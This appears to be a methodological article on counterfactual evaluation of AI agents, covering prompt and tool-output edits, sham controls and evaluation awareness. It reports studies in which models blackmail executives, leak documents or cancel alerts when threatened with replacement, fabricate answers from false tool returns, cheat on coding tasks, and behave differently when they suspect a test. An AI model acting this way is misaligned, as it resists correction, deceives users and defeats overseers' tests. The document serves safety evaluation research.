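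An empty result resembles blanking, but the agent can take it to mean that the order doesn't exist. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined commercial data services that return no rows instead of reporting a problem with a query. Of 192 agent runs, 94 ended with an empty result of this kind. In 41 per cent of those runs, the agent wrongly reported that there was nothing to find, and in 12 per cent it invented a figure. It tried a different search term in only 11 runs and never recovered the data.

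*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents mostly admitted failure when they were denied access outright, but made up answers in up to 38 per cent of cases when a fault returned partial data. An evaluator who replaces the order record with an error might therefore see the agent decline to decide, while one who removes only the date might see it invent a date. Neither result shows what the agent would do if it had never looked up the order.

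As with the reversed refund policy, a false value can have a larger effect than a missing one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave agents accurate, misleading or no tool feedback while keeping the prompt and available actions fixed. Agents that benefited from accurate feedback could do worse with persistently misleading feedback than with none.

### Agents that trust false returns

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by giving them false tool outputs that looked normal.

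- Web search: the agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. For the current German chancellor, this was a former one (Olaf Scholz), an unrelated value (11) or an invented name (Teslan Fengrave).
- Sub-agent: a second model supplied summaries of papers and novels. The researchers replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones.
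- Code executor: the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, or between 2.01 and 101 in a more extreme version, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is calculated over runs in which the agent received the false content. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages for the first version of each edit.

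| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

High adoption is reasonable when a model has no other source, so the override rate is better evidence of excessive trust. It is also closer to a difference between arms, because the model usually answers these items correctly on its own. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had override rates of 33 to 40 per cent on a sample of 90 search questions.

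As with edited documents, how often agents adopted a changed output depended on the edit. They adopted unrelated search answers in 12.6 per cent of cases and invented ones in 36.9 per cent. With the code executor, they adopted 56.3 per cent of the smaller errors that kept the sign and 14.7 per cent of those that reversed it. A different mix of these two kinds of error would have changed the average considerably.

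Agents often made more calls when the tools returned false results, especially calls to the code executor. But the researchers used the same error each time an agent repeated a calculation, so repeating it could seem to confirm the false result. The written reasoning of two Qwen models referred to a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of the code-executor runs in which the models adopted the smaller errors, and often included the correct value too. Across all models, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers based on false search results or calculations included a warning to the user.

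For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also supplied the same false content as ordinary text in the prompt. The models adopted false search results 75 per cent of the time when the tool returned them and 77 per cent when the user supplied them. They adopted false calculation results 40 per cent of the time when the tool returned them, but 2 per cent when the user stated the number. Pasting a tool's output into a prompt can therefore give a very different result from testing the agent with the tool. The format may not be the only cause of the gap for calculations, because the prompt for the code executor also told the model to use the tool to solve the problem.

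The researchers then added one of three instructions to the prompts of these six models. This table shows how many percentage points the adoption rate changed on matched items.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the return with prior knowledge | −5.3 | −9.8 | −9.0 |
| Verify a conflicting return with another check | −4.0 | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| Disclose conflicts to the user | −2.9 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

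The instruction to compare also lowered accuracy when the returns were correct, by 3.3 points for web search and 4.5 for the sub-agent. The instruction to verify didn't lower accuracy in these cases. It might help more in practice than in this test, because the researchers removed the right answer from every set of search results, so another search couldn't find it.

Matching the items matters because agents choose their own searches, and an instruction can change which agents encounter the false answer. For GPT-5.4 mini, the raw adoption rate fell from 72.0 to 56.1 per cent under the instruction to compare, but only from 70.2 to 67.1 per cent on the questions where the model encountered the false answer both with and without the instruction.

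Other remedies had limited or uneven effects. Labelling search results as having low reliability, and telling the models to consider the label, lowered adoption by 4.0 points. Training on examples of good behaviour raised adoption in some models, while training on pairs of better and worse responses lowered it by 1 to 5 points. The researchers also shifted the internal states of three models in a direction associated with false returns. In Qwen3-30B, a small shift lowered adoption of false calculations from 58 to 45 per cent without reducing accuracy on correct returns. The largest shift lowered adoption to 3 per cent, but accuracy on correct returns fell from 100 to 10 per cent.

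### Swapped identifiers and empty objects

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, compared altering a value in a tool's output with returning an empty output. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. They then trained a simple classifier to read from the model's internal state which earlier tool calls had supplied information to later ones. These links form a graph of the task.

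They then edited the output of a tool call near the middle of each run and let the agent continue. Swapping a single identifier, such as an order number, had an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, while replacing the whole output with an empty object (`{}`) had an effect of 0.87. They interpret this as evidence that the internal state tracks the structure of the task more than particular values.

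However, the two figures measure different things. The first is based on the decoded graph's distance from the correct one, and on that measure the empty object had an effect of 0.00. The second, 0.87, comes from comparing the graph after the edit with the graph from the original run. Two runs can differ by chance, and an unedited rerun with a different random seed would have shown by how much.

Most of the swaps also had little chance of affecting later calls, since only 32 of 120 changed a field that a later call in the reference solution would use. The paper's appendix describes the swap in two ways, as inserting another valid identifier and as changing two or three characters. A valid identifier could lead the agent to the wrong order, while an altered one would probably make the next lookup fail.

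A recorded replay on another dataset better supports the contrast. Sun and Kazakov kept the calls fixed in 185 tasks, so the agent couldn't change its plan. The decoded graph changed by only 0.02 standard deviations after a swap, compared with 0.70 after an empty return. However, an empty return removes much more text than a swap does, and the study measured the model's internal state rather than its answers. To test reliance on an order number, an evaluator would need to swap one that the agent later uses and see which order it refunds.

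### Stating the expected change in advance

An evaluator who alters a value can state in advance how the answer should change. Turk (2026) did this for cancer treatment in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, using 224 patient charts and 12 kinds of edit. Before testing any model, Turk wrote down which charts each edit applied to, what text to change, how the recommendation should change and how to score it.

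One edit changes a tumour's status from HER2-positive to HER2-negative. HER2 is a protein that certain drugs target, so the model should stop recommending those drugs. It scores 1 if it drops all of them, 0.5 if it drops some or only expresses doubt, and 0 if it changes nothing. The average of these scores is the Causal Sensitivity Score. Grok 4.20 had the highest score of six models, although its original recommendations matched expert oncologists' recommendations least well.

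All six models did badly when Turk added or removed a past operation, scoring between 0.04 and 0.17 with the chart in the prompt. Turk repeated 100 of these tests with agents that used a tool to read the chart section by section, so the edits reached them through tool returns. Scores rose for five models, with the largest increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 0.07 to 0.27), while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05. GPT-5.4 read roughly the same sections as the others, which suggests that it received the change but didn't use it. The tool cut each section to 8 kilobytes, which may have removed notes that contradicted the edit.

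Such contradictions weaken the test. Deleting the record of an operation can leave other notes that describe the patient as "post-op", and a model may reasonably treat the missing record as a clerical error. Medical annotators flagged 29 of 49 sampled surgery edits as incoherent, for example because the edit added curative surgery for a patient whose cancer had already spread. Scores remained low on the other 20, but that is a small sample for six models.

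A rule that expects a refund would also give zero to an agent that noticed the edited order record conflicted with the invoice and withheld the refund until someone checked the date. Turk plans to give half a point to models that keep their recommendation and explain that the edited chart makes no medical sense.

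## Changing system prompts, and models that notice a test

The refund agent's system prompt contains a rule to apply the shop's published policy without exceptions. An evaluator might run the agent without a system prompt to find out whether this rule explains the refusals. The model's input then depends on its chat template, which is the code that joins the system prompt, messages and tool descriptions into a single text.

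### Absent, empty and default prompts

According to *Key Concepts*, a page in the official documentation for the Qwen models, a conversation without a system prompt gets a default one, which tells the model that it is Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, and that it is "a helpful assistant". The Qwen2.5 template adds this default only when the first message is not a system message. If the first message is a system message, the template copies its content, even if it is empty.

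| What the evaluator sends | What Qwen2.5 receives |
|---|---|
| No system message | A system turn with the default prompt |
| An empty system message | A system turn with nothing in it |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | A system turn with only that sentence |

Deleting the shop's prompt from a Qwen2.5 agent therefore replaces it with a default system prompt. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes such defaults as fairly common, because they help a model answer questions like "Who are you?"

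Qwen dropped its default system prompt with Qwen3. The same evaluation script, if it omits the system prompt, would therefore run a replacement test on Qwen2.5 and a deletion test on Qwen3, and an evaluator could mistake the effect of the different tests for a difference between the models.

The Qwen2.5 template also puts tool descriptions in the system turn, after the supplied or default prompt. The refund agent needs its order-lookup tool, so it would have a system turn even if the evaluator sent no system message.

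None of the three versions is a neutral baseline. An empty system turn may be rare in training data, and an instruction to be helpful could make the agent more likely to pay the refund. The evaluator can at least print the template's final text and check which version the model received.

### Removing, neutralising and reversing an instruction

Removing the whole prompt also removes the agent's role, its tone and every other rule, so the evaluator can't attribute a change in refusals to one line. Editing only the line about exceptions is more precise, and there are three ways to do it.

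| Edit | Text in place of the rule | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the line | None | Whether the agent refuses when the prompt says nothing about exceptions |
| Neutralise it | "Answer in the language the customer uses." | The same, with the number of rules and the length of the prompt kept about the same |
| Reverse it | "Make exceptions to the policy where this seems fair." | Whether the agent follows the opposite instruction |

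Suppose the agent refuses 90 per cent of the time with the original rule, 88 per cent with the neutral line and 20 per cent with the reversed rule. As with the reversed refund limit, the new instruction causes most of the drop, and the original rule explains almost none of the refusals.

### Was it the goal?

The same question arises when a model does something harmful after its system prompt has given it a goal. The blackmail scenario in *Thought Branches* comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, by Lynch and colleagues. In that study, a model working for a company learns from emails that the company is about to replace it or restrict what it can do. The researchers then check whether the model blackmails an executive, leaks confidential documents or cancels an emergency alert.

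Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, reran these scenarios on six open models while studying how assistants trust their users. Each prompt stated a goal explicitly, implied one (a "latent" goal) or gave none. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B took the harmful action before the researchers altered its internal state, with 25 runs per cell.

| Goal | Threat | Blackmail | Leak | Cancelled alert |
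|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Replacement | 76% | 96% | 56% |
| Explicit | Restriction | 76% | 96% | 64% |
| Latent | Replacement | 76% | 68% | 12% |
| None | Replacement | 64% | 4% | 0% |

The claim that the model acted because of its goal is well supported for leaking, where the rate falls by 92 percentage points without a goal. For blackmail it falls by only 12 points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. The goal may make blackmail somewhat more likely, but it is clearly not necessary, because the model still blackmails the executive in most runs without one. The average rate across the three scenarios falls from 76 to 23 per cent, which would hide this difference.

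Even for leaking, the goal alone may not be enough. Replacing a model that has a stated goal may also threaten that goal, so the 92-point drop could come from the combination of goal and threat. Separating them would take another arm with the goal but no threat, which this version of the test lacks. Swapping replacement for restriction doesn't help because both are threats, just as swapping the refund policy for another page that states a 30-day limit leaves the limit in place.

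The results also depend on the model. Llama 3.1 70B leaked documents in 80 per cent of runs with an explicit goal and a replacement threat, 12 per cent with a latent goal and none without a goal. It did not blackmail anyone in any of the four conditions. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's published rates because Lasnier and colleagues used a different model to grade the answers.

### CHIVE: finding the line that matters

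In those scenarios, the researchers already suspected that the goal or the threat might matter, but an unexpected behaviour in an ordinary conversation could depend on any line of the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). For its main evaluation data, CHIVE works as follows.

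1. Run the target model on a large set of prompts, with 30 responses per prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have an investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
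3. Let an investigator agent edit the prompt, sample 30 new responses and measure how the rate changes. CHIVE runs 5 to 15 such experiments per behaviour, towards the upper end of that range for evaluation data.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses (87 per cent), but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". With "upper" and "lower", it was wrong about 57 per cent of the time. With the original names but all the surrounding code removed, it was still wrong 93 per cent of the time, which ruled out the rest of the script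 as the cause.

Two of the examples Karvonen and colleagues selected involve system prompts. One model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. The investigation traced this to a line telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another model invented a file name for a tool call because its prompt required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. Neither line was an instruction to behave harmfully. The second seems to have caused the invention by ruling out the response the model would otherwise have given, so an evaluator looking only for instructions to invent things would have missed it.

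Tool descriptions can affect a model's behaviour in the same way. When a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared only as the default value for a different tool. Changing the default stopped the behaviour.

To build a test set, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that an edit changes a behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, labelled it false if the change was at most 15, and excluded claims in between. With 30 responses per arm, chance alone can shift a measured difference by about 25 points in either direction, so the wide gap between thresholds prevents most labelling errors. It also excludes many weaker effects. A behaviour that starts at 30 per cent can't fall by 50 points, so a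 claim that an edit reduces it can't be labelled true.

Three filters, each based on a language model, removed unsuitable claims:

- Vague mechanisms: a judge scored each explanation for how concrete it was. A story whose hero gets a certain name when several elements happen to occur together would score low.
- Unstable edits: another agent received only a description of the edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and carried it out afresh. The claim stayed only if the result was the same. About 90 per cent passed.
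- Confounded edits: a judge who did not know the outcome compared the two prompts and flagged edits that had changed more than one thing. Again, about 90 per cent passed.

For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing true and false claims. The filters favour behaviours with a clear cause, so the final set can't show how often a single line explains what a model does.

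An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator model. This doesn't include the cost of running the target model, which the researchers hosted on their own servers.

### Reading the model's internal state instead

If a tool could read the cause of a behaviour from the model's internal activations, evaluators might not need to edit the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested three candidates. Activation oracles are models that answer questions about activations, natural-language autoencoders describe activations in words, and sparse autoencoders break them into labelled features.

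A predictor model read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also call one of the tools up to five times. The scores for the Gemma claims are the chance that a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
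|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The results were similar for a second target model and for the unfiltered claims. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the link between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly described one as causing the other in only three. Its descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered accuracy on true claims from 73 to 63 per cent and raised it on false ones from 74 to 81 per cent.

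This matters for system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a new model. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a statement in a recent Anthropic card that a model saw its bypass of a permission as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it seen this as illegitimate, which is a claim about a different context. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive and checking them with interventions where possible. Most of the behaviours in the study were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might do better on more complex ones. But their poor results on cases that are easy to check are a reason to doubt them on harder ones.

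The team also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own answers, then tested them on a type of question that was not in the training data. A user had given an opinion on a moral dilemma, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes and the larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no. After training, the small model recognised 82 per cent of the cases in which the opinion had mattered, with 9 per cent false alarms, while the large one recognised only 11 per cent, with no false alarms. In a separate experiment, models trained on data about another model predicted that model's behaviour as well as it did itself after the same training. The researchers therefore found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

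### When an edit looks like a test

An edit can also change behaviour by making the conversation look like a test. A support conversation with no system prompt, or with a page of random words as a search result, is unlike anything a shop would send to the model. If the agent becomes more careful because of this, the evaluator may attribute the change to the missing text. In the earlier breakdown of a measured effect, this counts as information added by the substitute, although here the added information, that the conversation is a test, is true.

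Suppose a model treats a share $s$ of its runs as tests, and misbehaves at rate $p_{\text{test}}$ in those runs and $p_{\text{real}}$ in the others. If an edit raises the share to $s'$ and has no other effect, the overall rate changes by

$$(s' - s)\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{real}})$$

If a model misbehaved in 5 per cent of the runs where it suspected a test and 35 per cent of the others, an awkward edit that raised suspicion from 10 to 50 per cent of runs would lower misbehaviour by 12 percentage points. If that edit deleted a line about pursuing a goal, the goal would seem to cause misbehaviour even if the model had ignored it. The error can also go the other way, because a line telling a model to achieve its goal at any cost may itself look like part of a test, and removing it could make the model less suspicious.

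Some evidence suggests that a missing system prompt can make a model suspect a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether they were in an evaluation or talking to a real user. When the system prompt told them they were deployed, they still answered "evaluation" in 15 to 55 per cent of cases. With an empty system prompt, the rate was about the same or higher. Text written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with text in an ordinary style.

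These rates may overstate how often models suspect a test unprompted, because the question raises the possibility of one. The researchers had also paired the paragraphs with programming questions at random, which could have made the prompts look odd. Still, style affected the rates, so it may also matter in replacement text. A formal, carefully referenced refund policy, for example, could look more like a test than the shop's own page.

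A model may also distinguish evaluation from deployment without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six open models. The classifiers for all six separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on the scale used for the CHIVE predictors. This shows that the internal states contain information that separates the two sets of prompts, but not that this information affects the models' answers. The two sets may also differ in other ways.

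The clearest evidence that a cue about testing can change behaviour comes from a small experiment in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
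|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The added line left the task unchanged, but it could have worked as a warning as well as a clue. The findings come from one environment and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that a cue with little effect on one model can have a large effect on its successor. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a substitute that worked on last year's model is still safe to use. In peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark, which wasn't designed as a trap.

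Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, has produced similar findings. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. But models that suspect a test may not always behave better. Baek and colleagues argue that some models misbehave in tests to give researchers the interesting result they seem to want. An evaluator therefore can't assume which way an awkward edit will change the result.

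### What recent system cards report

Developers now treat evaluation awareness as a limit on their own safety tests. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always say so when it suspected a test. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5 the same month, it reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

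Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card's figure of 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The CHIVE results are another reason for caution, because such tools rarely revealed a link between an internal state and a choice. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without a cue, as peralice did, would measure the effect directly.

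OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", which includes reasoning about how the model's work will be graded. A September update adds that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, which tests whether the model can be tricked into breaking its rules. Evaluators can make the same comparison between the original and edited versions of a system prompt. If 2 per cent of responses mention a test with the original prompt and 20 per cent do without it, the evaluator should doubt that the missing instructions explain the whole change in behaviour. Similar rates would be less conclusive because, as the report acknowledges,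 a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

### Tests built from real usage

A more direct remedy is to start from real conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two ways to do this. LURE replays a real session with an agent and adds the test request at the end. Deployment simulation takes the beginning of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next response. Models mention being tested about as rarely in these simulations as in production traffic.

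OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a deployment simulation. According to the analyst firm Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its programming agent, and Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested the model on challenging requests from production. These tests compare models, but an evaluator could also compare prompts with a recorded replay of the same material, which would provide a realistic starting point. The evaluator would edit one line of a real system prompt and sample the next response with the original and edited versions.

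Using real conversations doesn't remove every cue that a model is being tested. The earlier turns usually come from another model, so they may be off-policy for the one being tested, and the edited line still has to fit the rest of the prompt. Real conversations also include few of the situations that safety tests are about. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, says many of the relevant risks occur only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet handle in deployment. A model that knows how people usually use it could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

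The institute's design helps to find out what leads a model to identify a run as a test. Researchers took records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, a programming agent, summarised the tasks and ran them in the institute's evaluation software. If a model identifies these runs as tests more often than the original sessions, the software or the summaries must be causing the difference. If it identifies purpose-built test tasks as tests even more often in the same software, the tasks themselves also contribute.

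When real material isn't suitable, the evaluator can make artificial material more realistic. Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model simulates the user and the tools for another, has a filter that scores each message for realism and sends it back for revision if the score is too low. A further check is to ask the target model to tell test transcripts from real ones, which can detect awareness that the model doesn't mention unprompted. The evaluator could do the same for a prompt edit by showing the model the original and edited prompts and asking which one comes from a real deployment. If the model reliably picks the original, the edit is recognisable, although the model may not notice it without being asked.

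## How a safety evaluation should choose and report its comparison

The right comparison depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. A team that plans to remove an instruction needs a different test from one that is worried about forged documents, even if both are studying the same refusal. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also starts with the objective. Its three stages, as listed in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), are defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

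### From the claim to the intervention

| Claim to test | Change to make |
|---|---|
| Would the agent act this way in deployment without the instruction? | Use the context that deployment would contain without it |
| Does the content of the text matter, beyond the presence of some text? | Matched replacement |
| Will the agent follow a wrong document? | Counterfactual edit |
| Which of many texts deserve a closer look? | Deletion, one text or group at a time |

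For the first claim, the evaluator has to find out what would replace the removed text. If the shop takes down its policy page, the search will probably return the next best match, so the realistic comparison includes that match instead. If the shop removes its whole system prompt, the chat software may insert a default one. The evaluator can make the change in a copy of the system and record what the model receives.

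The model's settings should match deployment too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. The model gave acceptable answers less often than a version trained only on correct advice. The gap was 1.2 percentage points with reasoning before the answer and 30.4 points without it. A test with reasoning switched on would therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves without it.

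Reading the original transcript is a poor substitute for changing the context and rerunning the model. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, Du (2026) took 1,190 questions that a small model had answered wrongly from retrieved passages, then added missing evidence, removed irrelevant passages or did both, and recorded which changes corrected the answer. A predictor that saw the question, the passages and the wrong answer correctly predicted the full set of results in 63.7 per cent of cases. Always guessing that no change would help, the most common outcome, would have been right in 64.6 per cent. The predictor had some success with individual changes, so transcripts can still suggest what to test.

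### A default design

If the claim is about content, a reasonable default has seven arms:

- the intact context
- a sham edit
- deletion
- two matched replacements, chosen or written independently
- a counterfactual edit, if the evaluator can predict the new answer
- a negative control, here a matched replacement for some other text

The main result is the difference between the sham edit and the two replacements combined. Because all of these contexts are edited, the comparison removes some of the effect of editing itself. The difference between the intact context and the sham edit shows how large that effect is.

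The best evidence for including a sham edit comes from *Compared to What?* by Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026). When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1 per cent. Without the paraphrase result, the first figure could be mistaken for evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

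Repeating the original prompt is not enough to rule this out. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models with four kinds of edit and three questions about each patient, which gave 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling, but in only two of those 14 did it also have a larger effect than a paraphrase.

These results don't prove that the other edits had no specific effect. The second experiment used only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too high. But the method can detect strong effects. When the researchers asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger one's.

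The sham edit should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On one of the medical questions, paraphrasing 60 per cent of the tokens instead of 5 per cent raised the share of changed answers from 6 to 14 per cent. For the refund agent, writing the limit as "thirty days" is a suitable sham for changing it to 60 days, but replacing the whole policy page should be compared with a full rewrite that leaves every term of the policy unchanged.

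Predicting the direction of the change also helps, because a count of changed answers can make a consistent bias look negligible. On short biographies, swapping the gender changed Qwen3-32B's guess between "professor" and "nurse" only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a man's biography to a woman's consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5. Measuring this shift required token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

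Du used length-matched controls to separate the effect of content from the effect of prompt length. In a sample of 382 failures, the share of answers corrected was 22.3 percentage points higher when Du added the missing evidence than when Du added unrelated passages of the same length. Without that control, Du found a gain of 32.8 points in another sample. Because the samples differ, the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of length. The first figure is still better evidence that the content of the added passages mattered.

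### What to drop when money is short

With 82 answers per arm (explained below), the full design needs 574 answers. If that is too many, the evaluator can drop the counterfactual edit first, unless the claim is about the model following false text, then deletion, and then the negative control. The control matters less with natural replacements than with masks or placeholders, which are more likely to disturb the model.

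The smallest version of the design keeps only the intact context, the sham edit and the replacements. With 82 answers for each, it needs 246 answers. It is better to split the 82 replacement answers between two pages than to take them all from one, because the second page adds only the work of writing and checking it. For a claim about false documents, the counterfactual edit takes the place of the replacements.

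Deletion is useful earlier, when the evaluator has dozens of candidate texts. Ten answers per version will reveal only large effects, since the 95 per cent margin of error on a difference can reach 44 percentage points. The evaluator should delete likely duplicates together, then test the most promising texts again with new answers.

New answers matter because lucky samples partly determine which texts show the largest effects in a screening run. Kaplan chose two behaviours for the main study because they had changed most in a preliminary run. With newly written questions, the drop in one of them shrank from about 18 to 12 percentage points. The preliminary estimate was imprecise, so some of this difference could be chance.

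### Reading the arms together

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The sham edit has as large an effect as the replacements | The agent reacts to edits in general | Make no claim about the content |
| Deletion has a large effect and the replacements a small one | The agent needs some policy page, or the replacements leak the limit | Read the answers and check for leaks |
| The replacements have a large effect and deletion a small one | The replacements mislead the agent, or it assumes a 30-day limit when it sees no page | Show the replacement alongside the original page |
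| The two replacements disagree | One leaks the limit or adds something new | Write a third and report all three |
| Only the counterfactual edit has an effect | The agent follows the page, but assumes the same limit without it | Report an adoption rate |
| The negative control has a large effect | The change disturbs the agent | Find a more natural substitute |

Agreement between deletion and both replacements is good evidence, because deletion can't leak the limit and a replacement leaves no gap. But these methods can still share faults. For example, if the help-centre article repeats the 30-day limit, all three will make the policy page look unimportant. Two replacement pages written by the same language model may also contain the same unwanted hint.

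If no arm has an effect, the counterfactual edit serves as a positive control. If the agent ignores even a 60-day limit on the page, the search result may never have reached the model, or the agent may get its answer entirely from elsewhere. The evaluator should check the model's input before concluding that the page doesn't matter.

### Checking the substitute

The evaluator can check a substitute in four ways before comparing the arms. The first is to measure its likelihood within the rest of the prompt and compare this with values from a few hundred natural prompts. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh flagged only texts less likely than 99 per cent of the originals, but unusually likely texts are also worth flagging.

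A low perplexity doesn't prove that a text is natural, because the most probable text can be very unlike ordinary text. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, and it is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But so many sequences have about 60 heads that nearly every real series of tosses looks like one of them. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes such ordinary outcomes as the typical set. For a sequence $x$ of length $N$, the condition is

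$$H - \epsilon \;\le\; -\frac{1}{N}\log p(x) \;\le\; H + \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average surprise expected per item and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. A text can fall outside this range by being too predictable as well as by being too surprising.

Repetition, such as a long run of placeholders, often makes perplexity misleadingly low. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating more of a text lowered its perplexity, although the text got worse. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) also reports that perplexity did not match the coherence of a model's output, since highly repetitive answers could score well. Even a normal score is only a partial check, because averaging over a long page can hide one very strange token.

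The second check is the leak test described earlier, in which a model sees only the substitute and has to give the refund limit. The third is a blind judgement of naturalness. The evaluator shows pairs of prompts to people or a separate model, who should not know how the agent responded, and asks which prompt contains the substitute. If they pick correctly in 15 of 20 pairs, the substitute is probably recognisable, since guessing would do that well only about 2 per cent of the time. A score near 10 is weaker evidence that the substitute is not recognisable, because 20 pairs could easily miss a subtle difference. Kaplan had two models rate how much each question looked like a test, and found that the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others.

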